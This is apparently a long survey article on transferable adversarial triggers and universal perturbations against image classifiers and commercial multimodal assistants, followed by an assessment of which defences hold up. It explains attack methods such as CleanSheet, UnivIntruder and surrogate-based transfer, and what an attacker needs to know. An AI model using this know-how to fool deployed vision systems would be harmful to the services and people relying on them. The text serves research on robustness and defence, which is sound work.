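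Even so, this is more direct evidence than Tao and colleagues' transfer tests that the dataset is partly to blame, because no network's weaknesses shaped the signals. But like those tests, it doesn't show whether another collection of photographs would produce the same triggers.

Some classes seem especially exposed. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, which an attacker can trigger with a small change to a picture.

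Other audits use both the data and a trained network. Neuhaus (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for spurious features in ImageNet by applying principal component analysis to a network's internal activity. This method finds the main ways a set of measurements varies. Neuhaus confirmed the findings by showing that a class's spurious feature alone was enough to make a classifier predict that class. This check is useful, but it doesn't test whether the feature can override an object from another class, as a trigger must.

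### Words that annotators favour

The link between triggers and training data is easier to see in text because words can be counted. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings of words that would mislead a language model when added to any input. Their search starts with filler words such as "the" and repeatedly replaces each one with the word estimated, from the gradient of the loss, to help the attack most.

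One of their tests used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single word, such as "nobody", to the start of the second sentence lowered the models' accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first.

The likely cause is how people wrote the sentences. Crowd workers saw a caption and had to write a sentence that contradicted it, and a quick way to do that is to write that nobody is doing whatever the caption describes. "Nobody" therefore became strong evidence for a contradiction. Wallace and colleagues measured such links with pointwise mutual information:

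PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) · p(class) ) ]

The PMI is zero if the word is unrelated to the class, and positive if the two occur together more often than chance would predict. If a third of all pairs were contradictions, but 90% of the pairs containing "nobody" were, the PMI would be ln(0.9/0.333), or about 1. The trigger words that the search found tended to have high PMI, so an attacker who had the dataset but no model could have drawn up a promising list by counting how often each word occurs with each class.

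"Nobody" is an imperfect example of a trigger because it can change a sentence's meaning. The search also found "championship", which doesn't contradict anything.

In another test, models answered questions by selecting a phrase from a passage. When one trigger was added to the passage, they answered 72% of "why" questions with "to kill american people". The trigger placed "because" just before those words, and passages often give reasons after "because".

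All of these models are much smaller than today's language models, so the success rates may not hold for larger ones. The same cause could still affect any model that learns from examples written on request.

### A "natural backdoor" that needs new labels

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (published as *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*) also searches ordinary image collections for possible triggers, but for a different kind of attack. It looks for everyday objects that already appear in photographs of other things. Suppose some photographs of dogs, sofas and bicycles include a hat. An attacker could relabel those photographs as "teapot" and train a network on the result. The network would then learn to answer "teapot" whenever it detected a hat.

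The hat occurs naturally, but only tampering with the labels connects it to teapots. Before the relabelling, hats are no evidence for teapots, so a model trained on clean data would not be expected to learn the connection.

The two kinds of search even favour different objects, so a list of candidates from one is a poor guide for the other. An object that appears with many classes, such as a hat, is convenient for the relabelling attack because it provides training examples of each class. The best object for an attack on a clean model is one that appears almost exclusively with a single class, as a trunk does with elephants.

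### Features without names and clues that models ignore

Searching a model only for features that people can name will miss other features. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but OpenAI could not find a "San Francisco" neuron or a simple combination of concepts, such as "California" and "city", that explained how. The information is probably spread over many neurons. An attacker could still exploit it with an optimiser, even though checking the neurons one at a time would not reveal it.

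Similarly, SNAFUE can't find a feature that is missing from its collection of pictures, and sometimes the pictures it returns have no obvious theme. In one case, they contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered. Making more synthetic patches didn't help much, probably because the patches kept exploiting the same weaknesses.

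The clothing experiment suggests that this gap may be large, since synthetic patches usually worked and natural ones almost never did. Either the collection lacked the right objects, or much of what misled the network doesn't look like any object. The blue pixels and raindrop-like ripples that Tao and colleagues found make the second explanation plausible. A developer who tests only for features that people can name could miss most of the triggers an optimiser would find.

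Searching the data has the opposite problem, because it finds features that models never use. An audit of Shah and colleagues' artificial dataset would have listed dozens of complex features as possible triggers, and it would have taken a test on a trained network to show that only the simple feature worked.

Models also rely on some predictive features that a fixed trigger can't supply. Wallace and colleagues found it hard to push models towards answering that one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models treat words shared by the two sentences as a sign that one follows from the other. A fixed trigger can't be made to share words with sentences the attacker has never seen, so it can't exploit this correlation, however strong it is.

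Counting patterns in the data would also miss errors that come from how a network represents pictures. For example, nothing in the labels obviously connects red cars with fiddler crabs. An audit requires access to the data, which OpenAI never released for CLIP. Researchers found by studying the model that CLIP confuses words with objects, and anyone could then confirm this with a handwritten word.

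## Does the attack work when the training data are unknown?

In CleanSheet, the attacker has all or much of the victim's training data. That is realistic for a network trained on ImageNet, but companies that train classifiers on their own photographs rarely publish those photographs. If triggers worked only for attackers who had the data, they would mainly threaten models trained on public collections, but otherwise almost any image classifier is a possible target.

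Most published tests can't settle this. Jalwana and colleagues reviewed 18 attack methods and found that the surrogate and target networks had overlapping training data for 16 of them. In nearly all the tests, the two networks also shared class labels.

### Two million pictures from the web

To find out how much this overlap helps an attacker, Jalwana and colleagues wrote a program that searched sites such as Flickr and Google for the names of ImageNet's classes and downloaded about two million pictures. They took small parts of this collection, removed by hand the quarter of the pictures that didn't match their labels, and trained surrogates on the rest, with about 1,000 pictures per class. Some surrogates only separated one class from everything else, such as tanks from non-tanks. Others distinguished 14 or about 25 classes, and ten of those 25 weren't in ImageNet.

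The targets were three networks trained on ImageNet itself. For comparison, the researchers repeated the attack with surrogates trained on the same data as the targets, with all 1,000 labels. The figures are average drops in the targets' accuracy.

| Surrogates | Web pictures, 14 classes | Web pictures, about 25 classes | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet and one ResNet | 40.3% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
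| MobileNet, DenseNet and two VGGs | 54.7% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and two ResNets | 61.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

Jalwana and colleagues conclude that hidden knowledge inflates the reported success of these attacks, and the last column supports their conclusion. But for the same mix of designs, going from ImageNet to 25 classes of web pictures weakened the attack by only 4 to 14 percentage points. Poor surrogates weakened it much more. A single surrogate trained on two classes lowered the targets' accuracy by 20.5%, and three such surrogates lowered it by 33.6%. A network that only has to separate tanks from everything else can rely on some trivial clue, so an attack on it doesn't need to disrupt the features that a 1,000-class network uses.

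The web pictures were also fairly similar to the targets' training data. ImageNet's creators had collected their photographs by searching the web for class names too, so the attacker lacked the training data but had pictures from roughly the same distribution, meaning the overall population of pictures from which the data were drawn. The experiment also counted any wrong answer as a success, which is an easier goal than forcing a particular one.

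### A little robustness in the surrogate

When a picture of a bus is altered so that the surrogate classifies it as "elephant", the target often classifies it as some third thing or still as "bus". Most researchers who tried to improve such targeted attacks worked on the optimisation, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) changed the surrogate in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*.

They used a series of ResNet-50 networks that had gone through different amounts of adversarial training, from none up to an ℓ2 limit of 5. With each network they altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, every one towards a randomly chosen class, changing no pixel value by more than 16 levels. Then they tried the pictures on other networks. These are some of the success rates:

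| Target | Surrogate without adversarial training | Surrogate trained at a limit of 0.1 | Surrogate trained at a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks, average | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For convolutional targets, success rises steeply until the limit reaches about 0.1, then falls, including beyond 1. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by less than a tenth of a level. For transformer targets, the best surrogate is somewhat more robust, with a limit of roughly 0.5 to 1.

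Where the peak falls also depends on what the attacker optimises. The table comes from attacks that directly raise the target class's logit. When Springer and colleagues used the ordinary training loss instead, a limit of 1 worked better than 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional networks, so the rise from zero is more reliable than the peak at 0.1.

To explain the curve, they tested whether networks share features. They altered one picture until the surrogate's last layer before the logits responded to it much as it did to a second, unrelated picture. If another network also responded similarly to both pictures, it must respond to some of the same patterns as the surrogate. In VGG16, the similarity between the two responses (1 means identical direction) was 0.33 when the surrogate had no adversarial training, 0.53 when it was adversarially trained with a limit of 0.1, and 0.33 again with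 a limit of 5.

Springer and colleagues infer that ordinary networks have surprisingly few features in common. An attack built on one of them may rely on a few fragile features that the next network lacks. Slight adversarial training produces a network whose features overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. They suspect that with stronger training, the surrogate stops using some fragile features that ordinary networks still depend on, so attacks built on it don't alter those features. This fits their finding that more robust surrogates worked better against targets that had also undergone strong adversarial training.

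These results help an attacker who doesn't know the target's design, but they are weaker evidence about unknown training data, because the surrogates and most of the targets were trained on ImageNet. The exception is CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels. The increase from 0.4% to 26.7% on CLIP suggests that models still share some of the features when both the dataset and the training method differ. But each of these perturbations was made for a single image, and a reusable trigger has to work on many images, which is harder.

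### Class names in place of pictures

UnivIntruder, the attack that Xu and colleagues compared with CleanSheet, uses CLIP as the surrogate. The attacker knows the names of the target's classes and roughly what sort of pictures it handles, and has some public pictures, which don't need to come from the target's data or show the same classes. The attacker doesn't train any surrogates or send trial queries to the target.

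Given the list of class names, CLIP can sort pictures into the same classes as the target. But existing attacks work poorly with CLIP as the surrogate. Xu and colleagues tested three earlier methods against ImageNet networks. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate, their average success rates were 41%, 65% and 67%. With CLIP, they fell to 9%, 11% and 28%. CLIP's different design may explain part of the drop, but the drop suggests that lacking the training data hurts targeted attacks much more than Jalwana and colleagues' untargeted ones.

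UnivIntruder gets round this by asking where the trigger moves a picture, instead of where the picture ends up. Let E_I be CLIP's embedding of a picture (its list of numbers for that picture), E_T its embedding of a text, x a public picture and T the trigger. The method computes two differences:

D_image = E_I(x + T) − E_I(x)

D_text = E_T(name of the target class) − E_T(name of what x shows)

If x shows a bus and the target class is "elephant", D_text is the step from the word "bus" to the word "elephant", and D_image is the step that the trigger causes. The search adjusts T until D_image points in nearly the same direction as D_text and away from the steps towards all the other class names. It does this over many public pictures, so the result is a single trigger for all of them.

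Subtracting E_I(x) is meant to remove the effect of the public dataset's peculiarities. Suppose the public pictures all have a slight blue tint and the victim's don't. A search based only on the final embedding, E_I(x + T), might use part of the trigger to cancel the blue, which would be useless on the victim's pictures. The tint shifts E_I(x + T) and E_I(x) by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels its effect. This works only to the extent that the tint adds a fixed amount to the embedding, which is an approximation.

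During the search, the program also tilts, shifts, resizes and partly covers the altered pictures at random, so the trigger can't depend on fine details of one model's response. This step is less original but mattered most. Against ImageNet networks, the full method succeeded 63% to 85% of the time, depending on the type of network, compared with at most 12% without the random changes. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the success rate by 11 to 21 percentage points on ImageNet and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

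### Averages behind the headline figures

Xu and colleagues report success rates of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on ImageNet for the most vulnerable network in each group. They count 85 networks in all, but their breakdown by collection adds up to 101.

| Collection | Public pictures used | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 96.5% | 87.1% | 99.4% |
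| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 94.5% | 85.0% | 98.2% |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | ImageNet | 85.8% | 71.6% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet | a larger relative of ImageNet, minus the shared classes | 67.1% | 27.5% | 85.1% |

In these tests the trigger could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255. Ten volunteers with experience in the field mostly noticed it, though they called only about a third of the pictures abnormal. When the limit was 16 levels, they saw no trigger in 64.5% of the pictures, but the attack's success rate also fell to 71.1% on CIFAR-10 and to an average of 30.4% on ImageNet.

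The choice of target class also matters. The main ImageNet results used "hen" as the target. Three other classes did about as well, averaging 64% to 69% success, but "labrador retriever" averaged only 23%. Xu and colleagues think that some classes depend on colours or broad patterns that are hard to imitate. Another likely reason is that ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a trigger that makes the network predict a dog can easily produce the wrong breed. "Labrador retriever" was still among the network's top five predictions 63% of the time.

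When Xu and colleagues grouped the results by type of network, UnivIntruder averaged a 69.7% success rate on ImageNet networks, compared with 52.9% for CleanSheet. The two attacks were about equal on VGG networks. The gap was largest on vision transformers, where CleanSheet was weakest. UnivIntruder succeeded on those 63.4% of the time, but its surrogate is also a transformer, trained on about two billion captioned pictures. The comparison shows that a very well-trained surrogate can make up for missing training data. It does not show that the data are worthless, or how much better UnivIntruder would do with them.

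### Hens in search engines and chat assistants

Xu and colleagues also tested the fainter trigger on four commercial image-search services, using 100 ImageNet pictures and again with "hen" as the target. The success rates were 84% on Baidu, 79% on JD, 68% on Taobao and 53% on Google.

These figures count a search as a success if the results showed hens, other birds, or objects that looked somewhat like hens, such as a purse with a similar pattern. When only hens counted, the success rate on all four services was still above 40%. Under the broader count, about six in every 100 random pictures should succeed without any attack, because about 6% of ImageNet's classes are birds. CleanSheet's low scores on these services may therefore mean that it had hardly any effect.

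The figures for chat assistants also combine two outcomes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named only the target, a hen, in 52% of cases and both the hen and the real object in another 28%, for the reported total of 80%. The figures were 34% and 30% for GPT-4, and 16% and 38% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o recognised the hen as an unnatural overlay in a further 24% of cases, which Xu and colleagues rightly didn't count as successes. The average success rate across all seven services was 69%.

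Even where the trigger fails, it can reduce the number of queries needed by an attacker who is able to query the model. One existing method needed an average of 10,522 queries to make a ResNet-50 give a chosen answer. The same method needed an average of 2,350 when it started from UnivIntruder's trigger, and no more than 12 for half of the pictures.

### The assistants of 2026

Tests on the newer models that have since replaced those assistants also use public image models as surrogates. They don't need a list of classes, because an assistant describes a picture in its own words, so the attacker picks a target picture instead. The attack succeeds if the assistant describes the altered picture and the target picture similarly enough, as scored by another language model.

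Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested five commercial models in August 2026 with 1,000 image pairs. The attack changed no pixel value by more than 16 levels. Its average success rate was 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report an average of 77.1% on ten leading models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them and sometimes made the attack more effective.

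Newer models show some signs of resisting these attacks better, but the improvement is uneven. Jia and colleagues' attack did worse on all three GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5, and worse on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8, but better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a different kind of test, where models judged whether an altered picture and caption matched, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that one attack worked about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models and 33% to 47% on two small GPT-5 models.

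Small tests can give misleading results. On the same six older models, Jia and colleagues' attack scored 85.5% with 100 pairs of pictures and 75.0% with 1,000. They had also used 100-pair tests to choose the attack's settings, which may have inflated the 85.5% score. Xu and colleagues' figures for commercial services are each based on 100 pictures.

Both Jia and colleagues and Nie and colleagues compute a new perturbation for every picture, so their results don't show that a reusable trigger would work. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of Jia and colleagues' method to make a single fixed perturbation. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 93.0% of the pictures used to make it but only 3.3% of new ones.

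Lu and colleagues then designed a reusable perturbation. They built it from 20 ordinary photographs, and it succeeded on new pictures 61.7% of the time on GPT-4o, 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% on Claude. With two photographs, the rate on GPT-4o was 9%. Their threshold for a match was also looser than Jia and colleagues'. On a stricter measure, GPT-4o's description contained all three of the target's keywords only 9.9% of the time.

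Lu and colleagues also tried UnivIntruder, which reached only 17.9% on GPT-4o, far below the 54% that Xu and colleagues had reported. But Xu and colleagues wanted the assistant to mention a hen, while Lu and colleagues wanted it to describe a particular photograph, which may show a whole scene. UnivIntruder works from a few words, which give it much less information about such a photograph than about a hen.

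### What the attacker has to know

An attacker benefits from having the exact training pictures but doesn't need them. Jalwana and colleagues used pictures from the web instead, and Xu and colleagues used a public model. CleanSheet still worked on CIFAR-10 when the attacker and victim had separate halves of the data.

The class names don't need to be exact either. When Xu and colleagues gave the attacker loose paraphrases, such as "heavy-duty lorry" for "truck", success fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Adding 1,000 irrelevant names to the list made little difference. But when the search used only the name of the target class, success on ImageNet networks dropped to between 14% and 25%, so the attacker needs a fair idea of the model's other classes.

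Names are useful only if the public model can match them to the right images. Xu and colleagues tested this with a network that recognises 83 celebrities, whose faces CLIP can't reliably match to their names. The names worked less well than a single photograph of each person, and four photographs per person raised the success rate above 90%. This version of the attack also adjusted the trigger to fit each face, rather than using one fixed pattern.

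The attack therefore needs a surrogate model that has learned from similar pictures. For everyday objects, anyone can download one and use a list of names to specify what it should look for. For a factory's own machine parts or a company's own staff, a public model has probably learned too little, so the attacker would first have to obtain some pictures of them.

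## Which defences work?

Researchers designed most defences against triggers to catch planted backdoors, which add a rule to the network's weights that its task doesn't need. For example, a backdoored network might classify any sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. A defender can look for neurons that react only to the square, or for inputs that make the network behave oddly. A natural trigger gives the defender much less to look for. When a trunk pasted into an image makes a network classify it as an elephant, the network is using what it learned from real elephants.

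### Repairing a model that isn't broken

Pruning removes the weights or neurons that matter least on clean pictures. It can remove a planted backdoor because the neurons that detect the yellow square are inactive on those pictures. It tends to leave the neurons that detect trunks, because they are active on every elephant. Ge and colleagues tried CleanSheet on 68 pruned networks, and its success barely changed on several designs. Where its success dropped sharply, the network's accuracy dropped too. In one test on house numbers, removing 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by 15.1%.

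Tao and colleagues tested Fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons and then trains the network a little more on clean pictures. They pruned CIFAR-10 networks until accuracy fell by almost two percentage points, then searched the pruned networks for new triggers. Patch triggers worked as well as before, and feature-based triggers worked only slightly less well.

Fine-tuning skips the pruning and continues training the network on clean data. In neural attention distillation, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network, then trains the original to respond most strongly to the same parts of each picture as the copy. Ge and colleagues applied both methods to 16 networks, using a tenth of the training data for the fine-tuning. CleanSheet's average success was 96.4% before any repair and 85.3% after distillation. The printed results give an average of 88% after fine-tuning, but two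 columns of the CIFAR-10 results seem to be swapped. As printed, they would mean that a little extra training cut one network's accuracy from 91% to 67%. Swapping them back lowers the average to about 85%. With either figure, the attack still usually succeeded after fine-tuning.

After distillation, CleanSheet's success rate varied by architecture. It still succeeded 92% of the time on ResNets but only 79% on ShuffleNets, with a low of 64%. Its surrogate models included ResNets but no ShuffleNets. A trigger that barely transfers to a network will probably fail more often when distillation changes the network's weights.

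Ge and colleagues attribute the general result to the fact that their attack uses the network's normal ability to classify. More training on clean images of elephants does not weaken the link between trunks and "elephant", and may strengthen it.

### Inputs that don't look strange enough

Other defences leave the model alone and try to catch the altered picture on its way in. STRIP blends each incoming picture with many clean ones and measures how uncertain the answers are, using the entropy

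H = −Σ p · ln p

where p runs over the class probabilities. Blend a bus with a dog and the network might split its answer evenly, for an entropy of 0.69. If the bus carries a planted trigger, the network may still give the target class 99%, for an entropy of about 0.06. STRIP therefore rejects pictures whose entropy stays suspiciously low, with a threshold meant to reject only 1% of clean ones.

CleanSheet's images evaded STRIP 98.3% of the time, averaged over 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The test was meaningless for four of those networks because the calculated entropy threshold was below zero. Entropy can't be negative, so STRIP could never have rejected an image. Excluding those four networks lowers the average only to 97.8%.

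Blending probably weakens a natural trigger like any other feature. At half strength, CleanSheet's triggers worked on roughly half of the CIFAR pictures or fewer, so a blended picture no longer gives the consistent prediction that STRIP checks for. Tao and colleagues got slightly better results from STRIP on 20 ImageNet networks. It missed fewer than 20% of the pictures with triggers on four networks when the triggers were general-purpose patches, on one when they were patches made for a single class, and on none when they were feature-based.

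Beatrix examines the network's internal activity instead. It calculates how strongly features occur together, and flags a class if the pictures assigned to it deviate too far from the clean pattern, with a score above e² (about 7.4). CleanSheet's highest score on the same 18 networks was 5.5, so Beatrix flagged none of them. Fourteen scored above 2, and a lower threshold might have caught some, but Ge and colleagues don't report how many false alarms that would cause.

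Activation Clustering also failed in tests by Tao and colleagues. This method splits the pictures assigned to a class into two groups by the activity they produce in the last hidden layer. Two clearly separate groups suggest that one contains pictures with a trigger, but many clean sets separated more clearly than the contaminated ones.

Xu and colleagues tested a check tailored to their own attack, UnivIntruder. They compressed, blurred or shifted each picture slightly and measured how far its CLIP embedding moved, expecting the embeddings of pictures containing the attack's trigger to move further. Under all six changes, the distances for clean and triggered pictures overlapped heavily. This is expected, since UnivIntruder optimises its trigger to survive random changes.

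So far, these methods would stop someone who had planted a backdoor. They do little about an attacker with a natural one.

### Guarantees for small patches

PatchCleanser provides a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the network's answer, which is a stronger guarantee than detection. It covers part of the picture with a black mask, tries the mask in every position, and compares the answers. If they disagree, it adds a second mask. When the masks are large enough, at least one position hides the whole patch. The proof also requires the network to classify the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. This is hard to meet for large triggers, because a mask that could hide a trigger spread over half the picture would also hide most of the bus.

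Tao and colleagues could certify 0.2% of the pictures with natural patches and none of those with the three other types of trigger they tested. They attribute this to the triggers being too large or too spread out. That clearly fits triggers that alter the entire picture, but it fits the patches less obviously, since one covered only 0.9% of an ImageNet picture. However, their search limits how many pixels change without requiring them to be close together, so a "patch" may be scattered more widely than a mask can cover.

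Another method certifies networks against faint universal perturbations. It guaranteed the right answer for 66% of handwritten digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but for none once Tao and colleagues added a natural patch.

These guarantees are still useful. They stop an attacker who uses one compact sticker or one faint pattern within the stated limit, but attackers don't have to stay within that limit.

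### Adversarial training against a blind attacker

Adversarial training has a better chance of working because it changes what the network learns. Ge and colleagues tried the CleanSheet attack on seven publicly available CIFAR-100 networks trained this way to resist changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value. The attack succeeded about 19% of the time on average, compared with 97.5% on ordinary CIFAR-100 networks. Its success rate ranged from 5.6% to 33.8%, depending on the network and on how they measured the trigger's size.

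That large improvement comes with lower accuracy on clean pictures. The seven robust networks were between 57% and 69% accurate, while the ordinary networks in the fine-tuning test were between 68% and 75% accurate, even though most were much smaller and should have been at a disadvantage. The more accurate robust networks also tended to be less protected. The attack succeeded less than 7% of the time against the least accurate one and 25% to 30% of the time against the most accurate.

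UnivIntruder also did much worse against robust networks. It succeeded between 14.7% and 30.4% of the time on 13 robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with an average of 96.5% on ordinary ones. Some of the robust networks were more than 95% accurate, so robustness can come with only a small loss of accuracy, but those networks had trained on extra data, typically millions of pictures. Failed attacks could still cause mistakes. The robust networks labelled only 56% to 64% of the altered pictures correctly, so many of the rest got a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted.

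### The same defence against an attacker who can look inside

Tao and colleagues' results were much less encouraging. They downloaded five ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training, and searched each one for triggers. On the mildly robust networks, patches consistently succeeded more than 70% of the time. The patches stopped counting as valid only at the strongest setting, an ℓ2 limit of 5, where the network's accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary network.

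The search still produced a trigger for the strongest network, but Tao and colleagues don't count it as valid because it is larger than the planted patch, which they use as their size limit. Anyone willing to use a bigger sticker could ignore that limit, so the lack of a "valid" trigger is weak evidence that a defence works.

The success rate of feature-based triggers fell to 20% on a network adversarially trained at a limit of 1, which was 70.4% accurate, but was 60% on the one trained at a limit of 3. Only one network was tested at each setting, so some of this difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that stronger adversarial training doesn't reliably give more protection.

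The two teams disagree mostly because they tested different attackers. CleanSheet builds its trigger on ordinary surrogates and then applies it, unchanged, to a robust network it had no access to. Tao and colleagues optimise the trigger on the robust network itself. A low score for CleanSheet therefore shows that its trigger doesn't transfer to the robust network, but that network could still have triggers of its own.

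The size of the changes also matters. A patch of 22 by 22 pixels alters 1,452 colour values. If it moves each by half the full scale, the change has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √1,452, or about 19. Even the strongest of the five networks had trained only against changes of length 5, so such a patch is far outside what the training covered, despite its small area. Similarly, *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial training against one type of change did not make CLIP-style encoders robust to patches or to perturbations measured by ℓ2 length.

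An attacker with no access to the target can also do better than CleanSheet did. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates to attack seven adversarially trained targets, which averaged 64% accuracy on clean pictures. Attacks from ordinary convolutional surrogates lowered that average to 47%, and attacks from adversarially trained ones lowered it to 9%. The test counted any error as a success, so it doesn't show that a reusable trigger could force a chosen answer. But the result fits Springer and colleagues' earlier finding about robust surrogates, and CleanSheet's poor results on robust networks could partly reflect its choice of surrogates.

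Adversarial training stops an attacker who can't inspect the model and relies on ordinary surrogate models. It slows down an attacker who suspects the defence and prepares for it, but nobody seems to have measured by how much for triggers like CleanSheet's. It is not enough to protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Training on the triggers themselves

If adversarial training fails because it uses the wrong changes to pictures, the obvious remedy is to train on triggers, as model hardening does. Throughout training, the defender repeatedly searches the current network for triggers, adds them to clean pictures, and trains the network to label those pictures correctly.

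Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network once with patches and once with feature-based triggers, then tested it with six types of trigger. All figures except those in the first row are attack success rates.

| | Original network | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature-based triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Patch in a fixed place | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
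| Dynamic patch | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Input-aware trigger | 21.0% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Composite, half the picture replaced | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Change of style | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |

This protection is worth the loss of about two percentage points of accuracy. Training on fixed patches also helped against patches that move around, so the defender doesn't have to foresee the exact trigger. It helped much less against changes of style. A defender would presumably want to harden a network against both at once, but Tao and colleagues don't report doing so.

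The composite triggers didn't budge, but many of those probably shouldn't count as triggers in the first place.

Hardening is meant to stop an attacker who can inspect the model, which makes it more ambitious than the defences above. The paper does not make clear whether its success rates come from a fresh search of the finished network or from triggers found earlier, so it is uncertain how well hardening works against that attacker. Hardening also needs a search that finds the network's real weaknesses. A tool that Sun, Agarwal and Kolter developed to recover triggers from poisoned networks found only triggers with a success rate of around 2% in a clean ImageNet network, and hardening against those would accomplish nothing.

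### Stopping a few neurons from deciding

Democratic Training, the 2025 method from Sun and colleagues, avoids the search for triggers. It starts from their observation that a universal perturbation makes a few neurons dominate the deep layers, which lowers the entropy of the layer's activity. The defender takes a clean picture and changes it in small steps, in whatever direction lowers that entropy most, without aiming at any class. Then the defender fine-tunes the network to classify both versions correctly, by minimising

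α · L(low-entropy picture) + (1 − α) · L(clean picture)

where L is the usual loss and α sets the balance between the two. To get the low-entropy pictures right, the network has to stop relying on the few features that dominate them.

Because the method has no target class, the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of classes. It needed at most 5% of the training data and took an average of 19 minutes per network. Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two percentage points. The method also worked against patches covering 2% of the picture, reducing their success rate from 60.1% to 1.4%.

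Three versions of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, using the same small amount of clean data as Democratic Training, left attack success rates of 17% to 46%. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, left a rate of 2.2%, slightly lower than Democratic Training's, but reduced accuracy by 11 points. Democratic Training's advantage over TRADES is therefore that it loses much less accuracy.

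To their credit, Sun and colleagues also attacked their own repaired networks. With full access to those networks, they built new perturbations that succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%. The same attack had averaged 81.3% before the repair. The remaining rate is high enough for someone trying to get a thousand pictures past a filter, though the researchers call it very low. It is still the best published result here against an attacker who can see the defended weights.

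Another attacker who knows about the defence builds a perturbation that keeps the entropy at a normal level. This attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on the repaired network, but that is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacker apparently optimised the perturbation on the original network and never got to adjust it to the repaired one.

Larger changes remain a concern. Sun and colleagues repaired a ResNet-50 using changes of up to 10 levels per pixel value. Against changes of up to 15 levels, the attack's success rate fell from 91.3% to 11.5%, which is no longer close to zero. UnivIntruder's main trigger can change pixel values by up to 32 levels, and CleanSheet's has no limit. The test didn't include either trigger or any transformers.

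### Cleaning the picture first

A defender who can't retrain the model can try to remove the trigger from each incoming picture or weaken its effects. Xu and colleagues tested three such methods against UnivIntruder on ImageNet. DiffPure adds random noise to the picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, which is meant to remove the trigger too. TPAP adds a small counter-perturbation. IG-Defense changes the activity of the most important neurons.

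| | DiffPure | IG-Defense | TPAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, before → after | 79.1% → 18.7% | 83.4% → 11.2% | 70.6% → 0.6% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures, before → after | 71.1% → 64.8% | 76.2% → 52.3% | 69.8% → 32.4% |
| Accuracy on altered pictures, before → after | 5.8% → 27.4% | 5.1% → 31.3% | 7.5% → 5.2% |

TPAP nearly eliminates the attack, but it also makes the classifier nearly useless, since only about one altered picture in 20 still gets the right label. DiffPure is the most usable of the three defences, but the attack still succeeded 48.8% of the time on CIFAR-10.

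Such defences also tend to work best against attacks that use the surrogate model the defender prepared for, a weakness that *MAPE* (2026) addresses. In its tests, the other defences did much worse when the attack used a surrogate with a different architecture. *MAPE*'s own method for eliminating perturbations held up better, but all the defences were prepared with convolutional surrogates and remained less effective against attacks built on a vision transformer. Every defence tested also lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

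These defences protect against an attacker who prepares a trigger in advance without knowing how the picture will be processed. An attacker who can run the cleaning step themselves can include it when optimising the trigger, and these tests don't cover that case.

### Keeping the training data secret

Ge and colleagues say that protecting the training data is the most effective and straightforward defence. They recommend restricting access to the data, encrypting it in storage and transit, and not revealing which public datasets a model was trained on.

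CleanSheet's own experiments suggest that encrypting the training data would do little to stop the attack, since it still worked on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had none of the victim's images. UnivIntruder doesn't need them either. Attackers can use other images of the same kinds of objects, such as trucks.

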